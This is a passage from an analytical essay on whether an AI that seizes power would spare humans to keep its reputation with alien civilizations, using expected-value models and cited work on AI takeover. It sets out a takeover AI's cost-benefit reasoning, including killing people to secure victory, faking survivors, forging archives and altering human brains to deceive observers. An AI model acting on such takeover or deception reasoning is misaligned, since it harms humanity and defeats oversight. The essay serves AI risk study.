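The open letter by Miller and colleagues, which Chakrabarti (2025) has revised, appeals to this audience. The revised version argues that treating humans well may make the AI look trustworthy to aliens, and that even a small chance of meeting them justifies the modest resources required. It adds that aliens may already be watching. They evidently tolerate life on Earth, since it still exists, but they might object to an AI that rebuilt whole star systems. However, any such watchers would also have let several mass extinctions happen, so their tolerance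 is weak evidence that they would defend humans.

### When expanding civilizations would meet

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, estimate when such a meeting would happen. They begin with the puzzle of why humans appeared so early. Getting from dead matter to a civilization probably requires several *hard steps*, each so unlikely that it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n hard steps within a time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 2⁶, or 64, times as likely to produce a civilization. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them two thousand times as long, so most civilizations should arise around those stars in the distant future. If planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, humans are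 among the earliest 1% of civilizations.

Hanson and colleagues explain this by supposing that some civilizations, which they call *grabby*, spread through space and prevent others from arising in the regions they take. This sets a deadline, because no newcomer can find the universe empty once grabby civilizations have filled it. A species that sees an empty sky, as humans do, must therefore have arrived early.

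In their model, all grabby civilizations spread at the same speed, visibly change the regions they control and never die out unless another displaces them. The researchers estimate the number of hard steps from Earth's history, taking six as a middle value and 3 to 12 as plausible. To estimate how often grabby civilizations begin, they treat today as a typical starting date for one. They infer the speed from the absence of visible alien regions. Ignoring the expansion of space, a civilization that began a billion light-years away and spread at half the speed of light would be visible from Earth for a billion years before it arrived. At 90% of the speed of light, that falls to about 111 million years. Seeing nothing is therefore much less surprising if grabby civilizations spread fast, and the researchers conclude that they spread at more than half the speed of light.

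On these assumptions, grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe, and each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Earth's descendants would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. With six hard steps and expansion at half the speed of light, the chance of a meeting within 19 million years is 1%. These estimates assume that Earth's descendants also expand. In the model, an AI that stayed home would wait slightly more than twice as long for another civilization to reach it.

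The puzzle is much weaker if only planets around fairly short-lived stars can support advanced life. If advanced life requires six hard steps and planets stay habitable for at most 10 billion years, humans could be close to the earliest tenth of arrivals, which is only mildly surprising. Hanson and colleagues reply that such a limit assumes advanced life must follow a path much like Earth's. Critics also question whether humans should assume they arrived at a typical time, and whether advanced civilizations generally want to expand. Hanson and colleagues call their own model plausibly oversimplified.

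*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) disputes the assumption that an expanding civilization would be visible. If machines spread without harvesting energy on the scale of a galaxy, an empty-looking sky is weaker evidence that nobody is nearby. The paper favors searching for alien artifacts, for example in images of the Moon's surface. An AI that took this seriously couldn't be confident it was unobserved, because a quiet civilization might see Earth without being detected.

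### Whether anyone else exists

Hanson and colleagues assume grabby civilizations exist and estimate how they are spread out. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord instead ask whether any other civilizations exist. The paradox is that the universe seems to have room for vast numbers of civilizations, yet we see none. The expectation that others exist usually comes from the Drake equation, which multiplies factors such as the number of suitable planets and the fraction of them on which life begins. Most people who use it enter a single best guess for each factor, but Sandberg, Drexler and Ord enter ranges that reflect how little scientists know, some of which span many powers of ten.

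The average estimate of the number of civilizations can be high even when there is a large chance that no others exist. Suppose there is a 30% chance that life almost never begins and a 70% chance that a galaxy like ours holds about 143 civilizations. The average is 100 civilizations, but there is still a 30% chance that humans are alone in the galaxy. Fortune (2018) reports that Sandberg used the same two figures to make this point. According to Quartz's *We may have answered the Fermi Paradox*, the researchers put the chance that humanity is alone at 53–99.6% for the galaxy and 39–85% for the observable universe.

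Critics respond that the result depends on how much weight the ranges give to extremely low values, especially for the origin of life. In the example, someone who thought there was a 5% chance that life almost never begins would put the chance of being alone at about 5%. Nobody has measured this chance, and scientists could reasonably choose very different ranges.

The analysis also concerns civilizations that exist now, whereas an AI could meet one that arises later. But parts of the observable universe are receding too fast for the AI ever to reach, so a civilization could exist there and never bargain with it.

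An AI could reduce its uncertainty about whether other civilizations exist before doing anything irreversible. If it found that life had begun independently on Mars or a moon of Saturn, it would have much more reason to expect them. But if it worked out how life began and found that this required an extremely unlikely event, it might conclude that it had no audience.

### What the light from Earth would show

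Human radio and television signals have been leaving Earth for decades, and nothing the AI sends can overtake them. If another civilization a billion light-years away starts expanding now, and it and the AI each expand toward the other at half the speed of light, they will meet in a billion years. Light from the conquest will reach the other civilization's leading ships after 667 million years, so those ships could learn of the conquest 333 million years before they meet the AI.

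The signal would be extremely faint by then, because its strength falls with the square of the distance. If a dish 100 meters wide could just detect a broadcast from 100 light-years away, a dish at 667 million light-years would have to be 667,000 kilometers wide, well over the distance from Earth to the Moon. A civilization with thousands of galaxies could presumably build one, but it would have to be watching Earth at the right moment, and a conquest might take only days. If it noticed the AI's engineering later, the light from the conquest would already have passed it. It couldn't ask its colonies farther from Earth to watch for that light, because the request couldn't overtake it. Only a civilization that routinely recorded the whole sky in great detail would have the evidence.

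Even then, the recording might show little more than human broadcasts ending, which could mean that humans had died or had switched to cables. The AI could also keep transmitting human-looking programs. Dispossession would be even harder to detect, because a change in land ownership emits no light.

### Witnesses the AI controls

The AI would control the evidence of its conquest, except for old signals from Earth. It could preserve honest archives, write false ones, or dismantle the Earth and leave no ruins. Another civilization might inspect the AI's mind instead, if both sides could do that safely.

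The open letter suggests that living humans could serve as ambassadors, but they would be hard to use as witnesses. In the example, the two civilizations meet 500 million light-years from Earth, so an inspector traveling at half the speed of light would take another billion years to reach it. The AI could bring humans to the border, but the other civilization would then see only the people the AI had chosen and would learn little about how the rest lived.

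Those people would also know very little about the conquest. A billion years is about 40 million human generations, and any surviving account would have been passed down under the AI's rule. People whose ancestors lost everything might sincerely testify that the AI had always treated them well. Keeping humans alive that long would also take continuous effort. Hanson and colleagues use an estimate that Earth will become uninhabitable for complex life in about 1.1 billion years, so the AI would have to shield the planet or move its people before a late meeting.

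The AI could instead kill all humans, store their DNA and rebuild a population before anyone arrived. In the example, its leading ships would see the other civilization coming 333 million years ahead, giving it ample time to prepare. The letter suggests that aliens might be able to distinguish survivors from recently created humans. But Chakrabarti also asks any AI set on destroying life on Earth to make sure it can restore that life later, and the AI would need the same ability to pass off recreated humans as survivors. The AI could also keep real humans but alter their brains so that they always seemed happy.

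If observers expect forgery, even genuine survivors are weaker evidence that an AI keeps its promises. In the earlier example of 1,000 AIs, 270 of the 340 that spared their makers were promise-keepers, or about 79%. Now suppose half of the 660 conquerors, whatever their type, produce convincing fakes. The observer sees apparently healthy humans in 670 cases, and 285 of those AIs are promise-keepers, so its confidence that any one of them is a promise-keeper falls to about 43%. If all the conquerors produce fakes, its confidence is 30%, the same as if it had seen nothing. An AI would then get no credit for sparing humans, and if it foresaw this, it would have no reputational reason to spare them.

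One defender of the argument concedes that this problem has no strong answer. The best reply offered is that an AI that really had spared humans would want others to be able to check, so it might keep durable records and welcome outside observers. This helps only if forgeries are hard to make. If every conqueror forged survivors but observers caught nine in ten of the fakes, seeing apparently healthy humans would raise the observers' confidence that the AI had spared them to about 67%. A civilization that had recorded old broadcasts from Earth could test the survivors by asking about programs that no archive on Earth had preserved, though it would have to allow for real humans who had forgotten them.

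Forgery also gains the AI very little if humans need only a small reserve. The AI gets to use that reserve until the meeting, but risks being exposed as both a conqueror and a liar. It would be much more tempted if sparing humans meant leaving them a large share of what it could otherwise use.

### Who the counterparts might be

Biological aliens would have reason to care about the fate of humans, since an AI that destroyed one biological species might destroy another. According to the letter, life may also have spread between planets long ago, so some aliens could be distant relatives of humans and resent the killing of their kin. That resentment would be a motive for retaliation rather than distrust. A civilization that had expanded for hundreds of millions of years would probably have built its own AIs, so the dominant AI might seldom deal with biological aliens directly.

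An AI loyal to its makers might react more strongly to the conquest of humans than one with nobody to protect. Its makers could be as weak relative to the conqueror as humans were, so the fate of humans is directly relevant to them. It might still accept a border agreement if it could keep its makers out of the conqueror's reach, but it would have good reason to refuse any deal that left them exposed.

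An AI that had destroyed its own makers would have less reason to object to another AI's conquest of its makers. If it reliably kept agreements with equals, it would know from its own case that a conqueror can keep them. If it broke them whenever it benefited, it might expect the same of everyone and insist on guarantees even from an AI with a spotless record. If humans were still alive, it might even worry that the other AI was loyal to them and would side with other makers against it.

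If AI is very hard to control, many of the AIs that reach the stars will probably have escaped their makers' control, and perhaps destroyed their makers. The counterparts most likely to hold conquest against an AI could then be the rarest kind. Defenders of the reputational argument reply that an AI can't know beforehand which kind it will meet, so it may want to keep humans alive as a precaution.

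### A cosmic host and its norms

Even an AI that had destroyed its makers might shun another conqueror if advanced civilizations shared a rule against conquest. Bostrom calls the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements dominate the cosmos as a whole the *cosmic host*. It could include civilizations that span galaxies, the builders of simulations, or gods. He thinks a host probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite. But he says it is far from certain, and arguably not even likely, that the observable part contains another civilization. Much of the host could therefore be too far away ever to bargain with the AI, whatever its opinion of the AI.

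Bostrom suggests that such a host could come to share norms if civilizations develop similar values as they mature, settle on rules through contact, or coordinate by predicting one another's choices. A *good cosmic citizen* would follow these norms and cooperate with others, though it might be free to use some of its resources as it liked. He compares it to a strong traveler sharing a sleeping compartment with people who all want the window open. The traveler could close it by force but may still have reason to respect their wishes.

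He thinks the host may care more about how cooperative a new AI is than about its goals. This could depend on how easily those goals are satisfied. Humans would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred, but an AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible might value the two equally. If AIs that escape human control tend to have competing goals that no amount of resources can satisfy, the host may want humans to keep control. If they tend to share one goal, and most of the host consists of such AIs, it may welcome another.

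None of this requires an AI to spare its makers. Bostrom is advising the humans who build AI, and he warns them that caring only about the welfare of humans and other life on Earth may be objectionable. But his emphasis on appetite gives observers another reason to care about conquest, because an AI that could expand across galaxies but refused to leave its makers one planet may be equally unwilling to leave a neighbor anything it could take.

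Critics of the idea note that each of its steps needs separate support. Advanced civilizations would have to reason in similar ways, coordinate across enormous distances, care about what happens elsewhere, and have preferences that outsiders could discover and had reason to follow. Some might hide or lose interest in the outside world. Rules agreed through contact might also cover only what each side could verify at the border, where it would be very hard to check how the AI treated a species 500 million light-years inside its territory. If one civilization could impose a rule with almost no effort, the result would be domination rather than an agreed norm.

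Researchers can at least test how today's language models respond to such norms. A forum post, *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, describes 30 dilemmas based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. ECL, or evidential cooperation in large worlds, is a version of the idea that distant agents who reason alike can cooperate without contact. In each dilemma, a model chose between protecting human welfare, reducing suffering and following the cosmic host's presumed preferences. It answered first without special instructions, then after reading principles based on a 90% chance that the host exists.

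Without the principles, Gemini 3 Pro chose the host's preferences 18% of the time, compared with 3–7% for two Claude Opus models and 0–11% for two GPT models. The principles raised Gemini's figure to 35% but moved Claude Opus 4.6 by only 3 percentage points. Another version of the principles kept the reasoning about policies that similar agents might share but removed all mention of aliens and simulations. It raised Gemini's figure by 25 points instead of 17, though it also dropped a rule giving priority to preventing severe suffering, which could explain some of the difference. Most of the results come from three runs, and the post does not establish whether the models were reasoning about the dilemmas or reacting to familiar words.

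According to the project's website, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, the dilemmas were designed so that cosmic-host reasoning and ordinary AI alignment would favor different answers. A model that deferred to the host therefore often had to give up an option that protected humans. The reputational argument instead assumes that sparing humans would please other civilizations. The experiment did not test whether a model would spare humans to win aliens' trust.

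### What they would bargain about after so long

Two civilizations that met in intergalactic space would probably have little reason to trade ordinary goods, since each would have abundant raw materials. They might exchange knowledge, but their negotiations could mostly concern where to set a border and how heavily to arm it. Hanson and colleagues leave open whether civilizations would fight over territory or keep the peace when they met. If distrust led a civilization with a million galaxies to devote 1% of its resources to defense, that would use up the equivalent of 10,000 galaxies.

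The two sides could avoid much of this waste by carrying out a deal in stages, such as withdrawing forces from the border a few at a time. A record of how the AI treated humans would matter more if the two sides had to share technology that either could turn into a devastating weapon.

News of the AI's conduct would also spread very slowly among its neighbors. At the galaxy density Hanson and colleagues use, a civilization with a million galaxies would be about a billion light-years across, so a neighbor on one side would wait about a billion years to learn how the AI had behaved on the other. By then, the AI's distant colonies might have developed different goals, so even the latest news from the opposite border would be weak evidence of how the nearest colony would behave.

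Another civilization might be judging the AI hundreds of millions of years after the conquest, and the AI could have changed by then. If it had a one-in-a-billion chance each year of becoming a different sort of agent, the chance that it was unchanged after 500 million years would be about 61%. An observer that thought 30% of AIs were promise-keepers would then put the chance that a known conqueror was one at about 15%, compared with 4.5% immediately after the conquest. If the yearly chance of change were one in a hundred million, the estimate would be almost back to 30%. An AI might be able to preserve its goals this well by checking copies of them against one another, but it would have to convince a counterpart that it had done so.

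Evidence of restraint doesn't age in the same way. Genuine survivors living under the AI at the time of the meeting would show that it was still sparing them, however often it had changed. After so long, the AI might therefore lose more by having no surviving humans to point to than by being known as a conqueror. But Hanson and colleagues allow that new civilizations could arise inside territory that an expanding one already controls, so an AI that had destroyed humanity could leave one of these alone and present it as more recent evidence of restraint.

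## How large the cost would have to be, and what treatment it would secure

An AI that expects later bargaining partners to learn how it treats humans will still conquer humanity if it gains more from conquest than it expects to lose in deals with them. Nobody has measured either quantity, but a calculation with invented numbers shows which guesses matter most and how little an AI might have to concede to keep its reputation.

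### A condition for restraint

Let p be the chance that the AI meets a counterpart with a valuable deal to offer. Earlier, p was the chance that all the premises about lost deals were true, but here it is only the chance of this meeting. Let q be the chance that the counterpart learns what happened to humans, and V the value of the deal as a share of everything the AI expects to own.

Deals between strangers can also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with humans. If that happens with probability f, an AI that spared humans can expect p(1 − f)V from the deal. If it conquered them and the counterpart finds out, the chance of failure rises by d, so the AI can expect only p(1 − f − qd)V. Subtracting one from the other leaves p × q × d × V, and f drops out. The AI therefore holds back if

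p × q × d × V > G,

where G is the gain from conquest, as before, but now measured as a share of everything it expects to own.

Most of the disputes in the earlier sections are about d, which is close to zero if counterparts think of humans as livestock, can read the AI's mind, or can split the deal into small instalments.

If p is 0.1, q is 0.1, d is 0.05 and V is 0.1, the expected loss is 0.00005, or one part in 20,000 of what the AI expects to own. These figures are only an illustration, but the result can be compared with the three main things the AI would give up by sparing humans: sunlight, time and safety from a rival AI.

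### The sunlight that falls on Earth

An AI that wanted as much energy as possible might build a Dyson shell, a layer of solar collectors around the whole Sun. People on Earth would freeze unless it left a gap for sunlight to reach them. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky estimates that the gap would lose the AI about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, or one part in 2.2 billion. He compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion but wouldn't send $77 to a stranger who asked, even though he wouldn't miss it.

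Yudkowsky is answering people who think a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He replies that an agent with no interest in a goal won't give up even a small amount of resources for it. Readers objected that Arnault gives a lot to charity, but he chooses the causes he gives to. Yudkowsky points out that if Arnault handed out $77 at random, he would run out of money long before he had funded every possible request.

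Reputation could give the AI the reason to leave the gap that Yudkowsky says it lacks. One reader asked whether Arnault would kill his mother for $77 if he expected other billionaires to hear about it. In the example, the expected loss of 0.00005 is about 110,000 times what the AI would lose by leaving the gap, even if it never leaves the solar system. If it later owns a hundred billion similar stars, the gap will take up a hundred billion times less of its wealth. Yudkowsky's argument succeeds against people who rely only on the size of the solar system, but it doesn't settle what an AI would do if others would learn of its conduct.

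Another reader, writing as a future "GPT-100", replied that if it gave humans an Earth, every earlier model would want one too. In the example, the AI could cover about 110,000 gaps of this size before their total exceeded the value of the deals it might lose. The objection therefore matters only if observers expect the AI to spare a huge number of weaker agents and not just its makers.

### The cost of waiting

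An AI that kept humans alive may lose less by leaving them sunlight than by delaying its own growth. Expanding its industry as fast as possible might boil the oceans or take the planet apart, so keeping people alive would mean going more slowly. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt guesses that this would delay the AI by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. He expects the AI to lose well under a billionth of the resources that AIs will eventually reach as a result.

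In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), David Matolcsi cites Toby Ord's calculation that a year's delay puts three galaxies out of reach forever, about one part in five billion of the reachable universe. Matolcsi adds that other civilizations might claim some of the AI's future territory in the meantime, but thinks the AI would still lose at most one part in 100 million by waiting a year. That is 5,000 times less than the expected loss in the example.

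These estimates are for an AI that doesn't mind when it gets its resources. If it discounts the future by 1% a year, waiting a month reduces their value to it by a fraction of about 0.0008, which is sixteen times the expected loss. At the same rate, a deal a thousand years away is worth less than a twenty-thousandth of its full value. An impatient AI therefore has more to gain from conquest and less to lose.

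A race between AIs would have a similar effect. Greenblatt notes that one competitor might lose a large share of the final resources by keeping humans alive, even if all the competitors together would lose very little. If a month's head start brought an AI an extra 1% of everything, giving up that head start to spare humans would mean losing 0.01, which is 200 times the expected loss.

### The risk that humans build a rival

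In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives what may be the best reason for conquest. Humans who have just built one superintelligence could build another, and the second might be able to threaten the first.

Suppose that leaving humans alone creates a 1-in-1,000 risk that they build a rival that takes half of everything the AI would have owned. Removing that risk is worth 0.0005 of the total, ten times the expected loss from forgone deals, so the AI attacks. If the risk is one in a million, removing it is worth only 0.0000005, a hundredth of the expected loss, and the AI holds back. The gain from attacking equals the expected loss when the risk is one in 10,000.

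Paul Christiano thinks the real figure would be far lower. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he argued that even a moderately advanced civilization could cut the chance of serious trouble from humans to much less than one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter suggested giving every person several superintelligent police, which would take few resources compared with keeping the person alive. At one in a billion, the AI's expected loss from the risk is about the same as its loss from the sunlight, and its expected loss of deals is about 50,000 times the two combined.

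However, the guards would have to succeed for a very long time. If the AI might not meet anyone for 200 million years, a risk of one in a trillion each year adds up to about one in 5,000, twice the break-even point. But as the AI spread, a rebellion would threaten a smaller share of what it owned. After the AI had settled a thousand galaxies, a rebellion on one planet could hardly take half of its holdings. Nearly all the danger would come early, while the AI still depended on a few sites within human reach.

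During a takeover, killing people might also help the AI win. A dominant AI can defeat humanity at little risk, but it could still have a one in a thousand chance of failing. If killing most people removed that chance, it would be worth about 0.001 to the AI, twenty times the expected reputational loss. Greenblatt thinks small motives to keep humans alive are unlikely to prevent many deaths during a takeover, and Matolcsi accepts that his scheme for rewarding merciful AIs wouldn't stop one from using nuclear weapons if they brought it closer to victory. So a concern for reputation of this size is more likely to protect people who survive the takeover than to protect anyone during it.

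Conquest might leave few people to protect. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin argues that Greenblatt underestimates how hard humans would fight back, and expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. If he is right, an AI that planned only to take human property could end up in a war and see reason to kill everyone.

### Which guesses decide the result

The table shows how much the expected loss changes when the inputs change. The low and high values are also guesses, chosen to be extreme but not absurd.

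| Input | Low | Example | High | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, a meeting | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Whether anyone else exists within reach |
| q, the truth comes out | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Whether evidence lasts and is hard to fake |
| d, the deal then fails | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.5 | What observers infer, and what can replace reputation |
| V, the deal's value | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Whether the deal prevents a war or only exchanges curiosities |
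| Expected loss | 0.00000000001 | 0.00005 | 0.11 | |

With the low values, the AI wouldn't leave a gap for sunlight to reach Earth unless it expected to own many other stars. With the high values, it would spare humans even if there were a one-in-five risk that they would build a rival and take half of everything.

The inputs are multiplied together, so a tenfold increase in any of them has the same effect, and the most uncertain ones matter most. Estimates of how common alien civilizations are leave p uncertain by a factor of perhaps 50, while q, d and V are each uncertain by a factor of 500 or more. The risk from humans is more uncertain still, ranging from Soares's worry, which might be one in a thousand, to Christiano's less than one in a billion. Unlike the other inputs, it is partly under the AI's control, because the AI can take away the computers that humans would need to build a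 rival.

An AI that didn't know which column was right would average them, and the high values would dominate the average. If it gave the low column a 90% chance and the high column 10%, its expected loss would be about 0.011, over 200 times the figure in the example. Similarly, if it thought there was a 90% chance that the risk from humans was one in a billion and a 10% chance that it was one in a thousand, the average risk would be about one in 10,000. Uncertainty therefore strengthens both its motive to protect its reputation and its motive to get rid of humans.

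### Letting tiny chances decide

Defenders of restraint often say that if an AI would give up almost nothing by sparing humans, a very small chance of an audience is enough to justify doing so. Christiano makes a broader version of this point. He guesses that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they don't believe in. With so little at stake, even a slight preference could decide the matter, and an AI that slightly disliked having humans around would kill them just as readily.

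One reader of *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* suggested that an AI would need few resources to hedge against a stronger power that valued humans. Another was suspicious of the idea and compared it to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that any chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it worth living as a believer. A familiar objection is that there may be an equal chance of a god who rewards the opposite. The second reader wanted some reason to think that powers who want humans alive outnumber those who want them dead, and by enough to justify the trouble of dealing with them.

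The chance that the AI loses its deal because of the conquest is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05, or one in 2,000, and the prize is a tenth of its wealth. This isn't much like Pascal's wager, where the prize is infinite. People insure their houses against fires that are about as unlikely. But if G is only the value of the sunlight, a one-in-200-million chance of losing the same deal would be enough to justify restraint, and nobody can estimate such small chances well. Suppose the AI estimates a 30-in-a-billion chance that conquest would lose it the deal, and a 27-in-a-billion chance that sparing humans would, perhaps because the counterpart admires ruthlessness. The difference of three in a billion, multiplied by a V of 0.1, is 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is less than the value of the sunlight. A small change to either estimate would be enough to reverse the result.

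An AI that ignored small chances wouldn't reliably spare humans either. If it ignored anything below one in 100,000, it would still count the one-in-2,000 chance of losing the deal but dismiss a one-in-a-million risk of rebellion, so it would spare them. If it ignored anything below one in a thousand, it would dismiss both, and would spare humans only if it had some other reason to.

An AI that acted on tiny chances of large rewards would be an unreliable protector, because anyone could change its behavior by describing a larger reward. It might spare humans to win favor with aliens it will probably never meet, then kill the humans after thinking of an even less likely observer who would reward it more for doing so.

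Greenblatt thinks it is possible, though unlikely, that an AI would slightly prefer to keep humans alive but never act on that preference. He observes that people and organizations almost never do a good job of meeting small goals that take few resources and are unrelated to their other work. He puts the chance that small motives to spare humans exist and are enough at about 70%, counting both kindness and trade with aliens. A commenter on his notes gave only 5–10% to trade with aliens and about 1% to the AI's own preferences. The commenter thought aliens would have to mind the loss of humans in particular, and not be satisfied with a trillion other happy beings. This objection applies better to rewards than to reputation, because a counterpart that refuses a deal out of distrust doesn't have to care about humans.

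### The cheapest treatment that observers would accept

An AI that wants to look trustworthy doesn't have to choose between leaving humans alone and killing them all. It could do any of the following:

- *Full independence*: humans keep their property and governments, and may build whatever they like.
- *Disarmament*: humans keep their property and govern themselves, but lose their weapons and the means to build AI.
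- *Dispossession with survival*: everyone lives, but the AI takes what they own.
- *A small kept population*: a few thousand people live in a place the AI controls.
- *Stored records*: nobody lives, but the AI keeps DNA, brain scans or archives from which it could recreate humans.

Suppose the risk of a rival AI is one in 1,000 under full independence, one in a million under disarmament, one in 10 million under dispossession and one in a billion with a small kept population. The next table gives the AI's total expected loss under each treatment, in millionths of what it expects to own. The total is the danger from humans plus the deals the AI would lose if observers weren't satisfied, which are worth 50 millionths in the example. Sunlight and delay are too small to matter here.

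| Treatment | Observers want survivors | Observers want human property respected | Observers accept only independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full independence | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Disarmament | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50.5 |
| Dispossession with survival | 0.05 | 50.05 | 50.05 |
| Small kept population | 0.0005 | 50.0005 | 50.0005 |
| Stored records | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If observers only want to see survivors, the AI does best to keep a few thousand people alive. If they care about property, it does best to disarm humans and let them keep the Earth. But if they accept nothing short of full independence, the AI would lose ten times as much by satisfying them as by disappointing them, so it gives up their deals and keeps only records. Under these assumptions, the observers with the highest standards help humans least. Granting full independence would be worthwhile only if the deals at risk were worth more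 than ten times what is assumed here. The AI would give up even more if humans were free to settle space, because a claim to just 1% of what it could reach would be worth 200 times the deals at risk.

The AI would have to guess which standard it will face, and this uncertainty helps humans because restraint requires the AI to give up little. Moving from a small kept population to disarmament means giving up about 0.5 more. If the AI is sure that observers will want survivors but doesn't know whether they will also care about property, it should let humans keep their property if it sees more than a 1% chance that observers will care, since 1% of 50 is 0.5.

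In a variation on Nelson's promise, Matolcsi proposes that future humans run simulations of AI takeovers and reward merciful AIs with real planets, giving more for better treatment. An AI that left humans alone would get ten planets, with deductions for anyone it killed on the way to power. An AI that preserved only a small free population would get two, and so would one that killed everyone but ran their uploaded minds in a virtual world.

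Suppose a real AI must give up one planet to leave humans alone, or a hundredth of a planet to keep a small population. If it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that it is in one of these simulations, it does best to leave humans alone. Between about 0.5% and 11%, it does best to keep only the small population, and below about 0.5%, to kill everyone. If Matolcsi offered nothing for keeping the small population, the AI would leave humans alone above 9% and kill everyone below that. Like the strict observers in the table, he could get better treatment for humans in some cases only by risking their extinction in others.

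Counterparts that judge an AI by its record use whatever standard they think predicts how the AI will treat them. But they can apply only a standard that they can check from a distance, and it is easier to check whether humans survived than whether they kept their property or freedom.

The treatments that take the fewest resources may also be the ones an AI would choose for other reasons. Greenblatt thinks preserving the Earth would take more resources than keeping humans alive in shelters, and that keeping them as uploads would take the least, perhaps a trillionth of what the AI has. By Yudkowsky's figures, human bodies need about 100 watts each, or 800 billion watts for everyone, roughly a 200,000th of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Soares accepts that an AI might save human brain states to sell to aliens, which would give it a reason to keep records even if it didn't care about its reputation.

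### How kept humans could fare

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives a reason for optimism about humans who survive. Farm animals suffer as a side effect of people getting what they want from them cheaply. A superintelligence would have no use for humans, so it would lack this reason to mistreat them. Once it set aside some resources for humans, running a safe and pleasant place for them to live would use only a fraction of those resources.

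An AI that kept humans to impress others would care about what visitors notice and could treat everything else as a drain on resources or a danger. It might limit births so that the population stayed easy to guard, stop people from learning enough to threaten it, and remove anyone likely to complain. *Living with AGI* imagines humans surviving "only as tightly managed pets or biological insurance," with controls on reproduction and engineered happiness. Its author doesn't claim this is the most likely outcome, and agrees with a critic that a superintelligence would probably prefer several separate groups with some freedom. Keeping several groups would make it less likely that disease or an accident killed all the humans, but the people in them might have no more say over their lives.

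The AI could also alter people's brains to make them seem happy. Greenblatt counts such a change as death when it turns someone into a very different person without their consent. He also mentions outcomes worse than death, which could result if someone used harm to humans as a threat. A counterpart that cared deeply about humans might make this more likely, since the AI could then demand concessions for treating them well. People in the AI's care are safer from this if counterparts treat what happens to them only as evidence about the AI, because threatening them would then just make the AI look worse.

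Disarmed humans who kept their property would be better off, but they might not keep it for long. A reader of *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* asked how a society could respect the property rights of dogs when anyone could cheat them out of everything. The reader suggested accepting that humans would quickly lose what they owned, and giving them a regular income so that no loss was permanent. An AI could do this very cheaply. But people living on an income that the AI can stop at any time are hardly independent, and a distant observer who saw them living in comfort might not be able to tell that they weren't.
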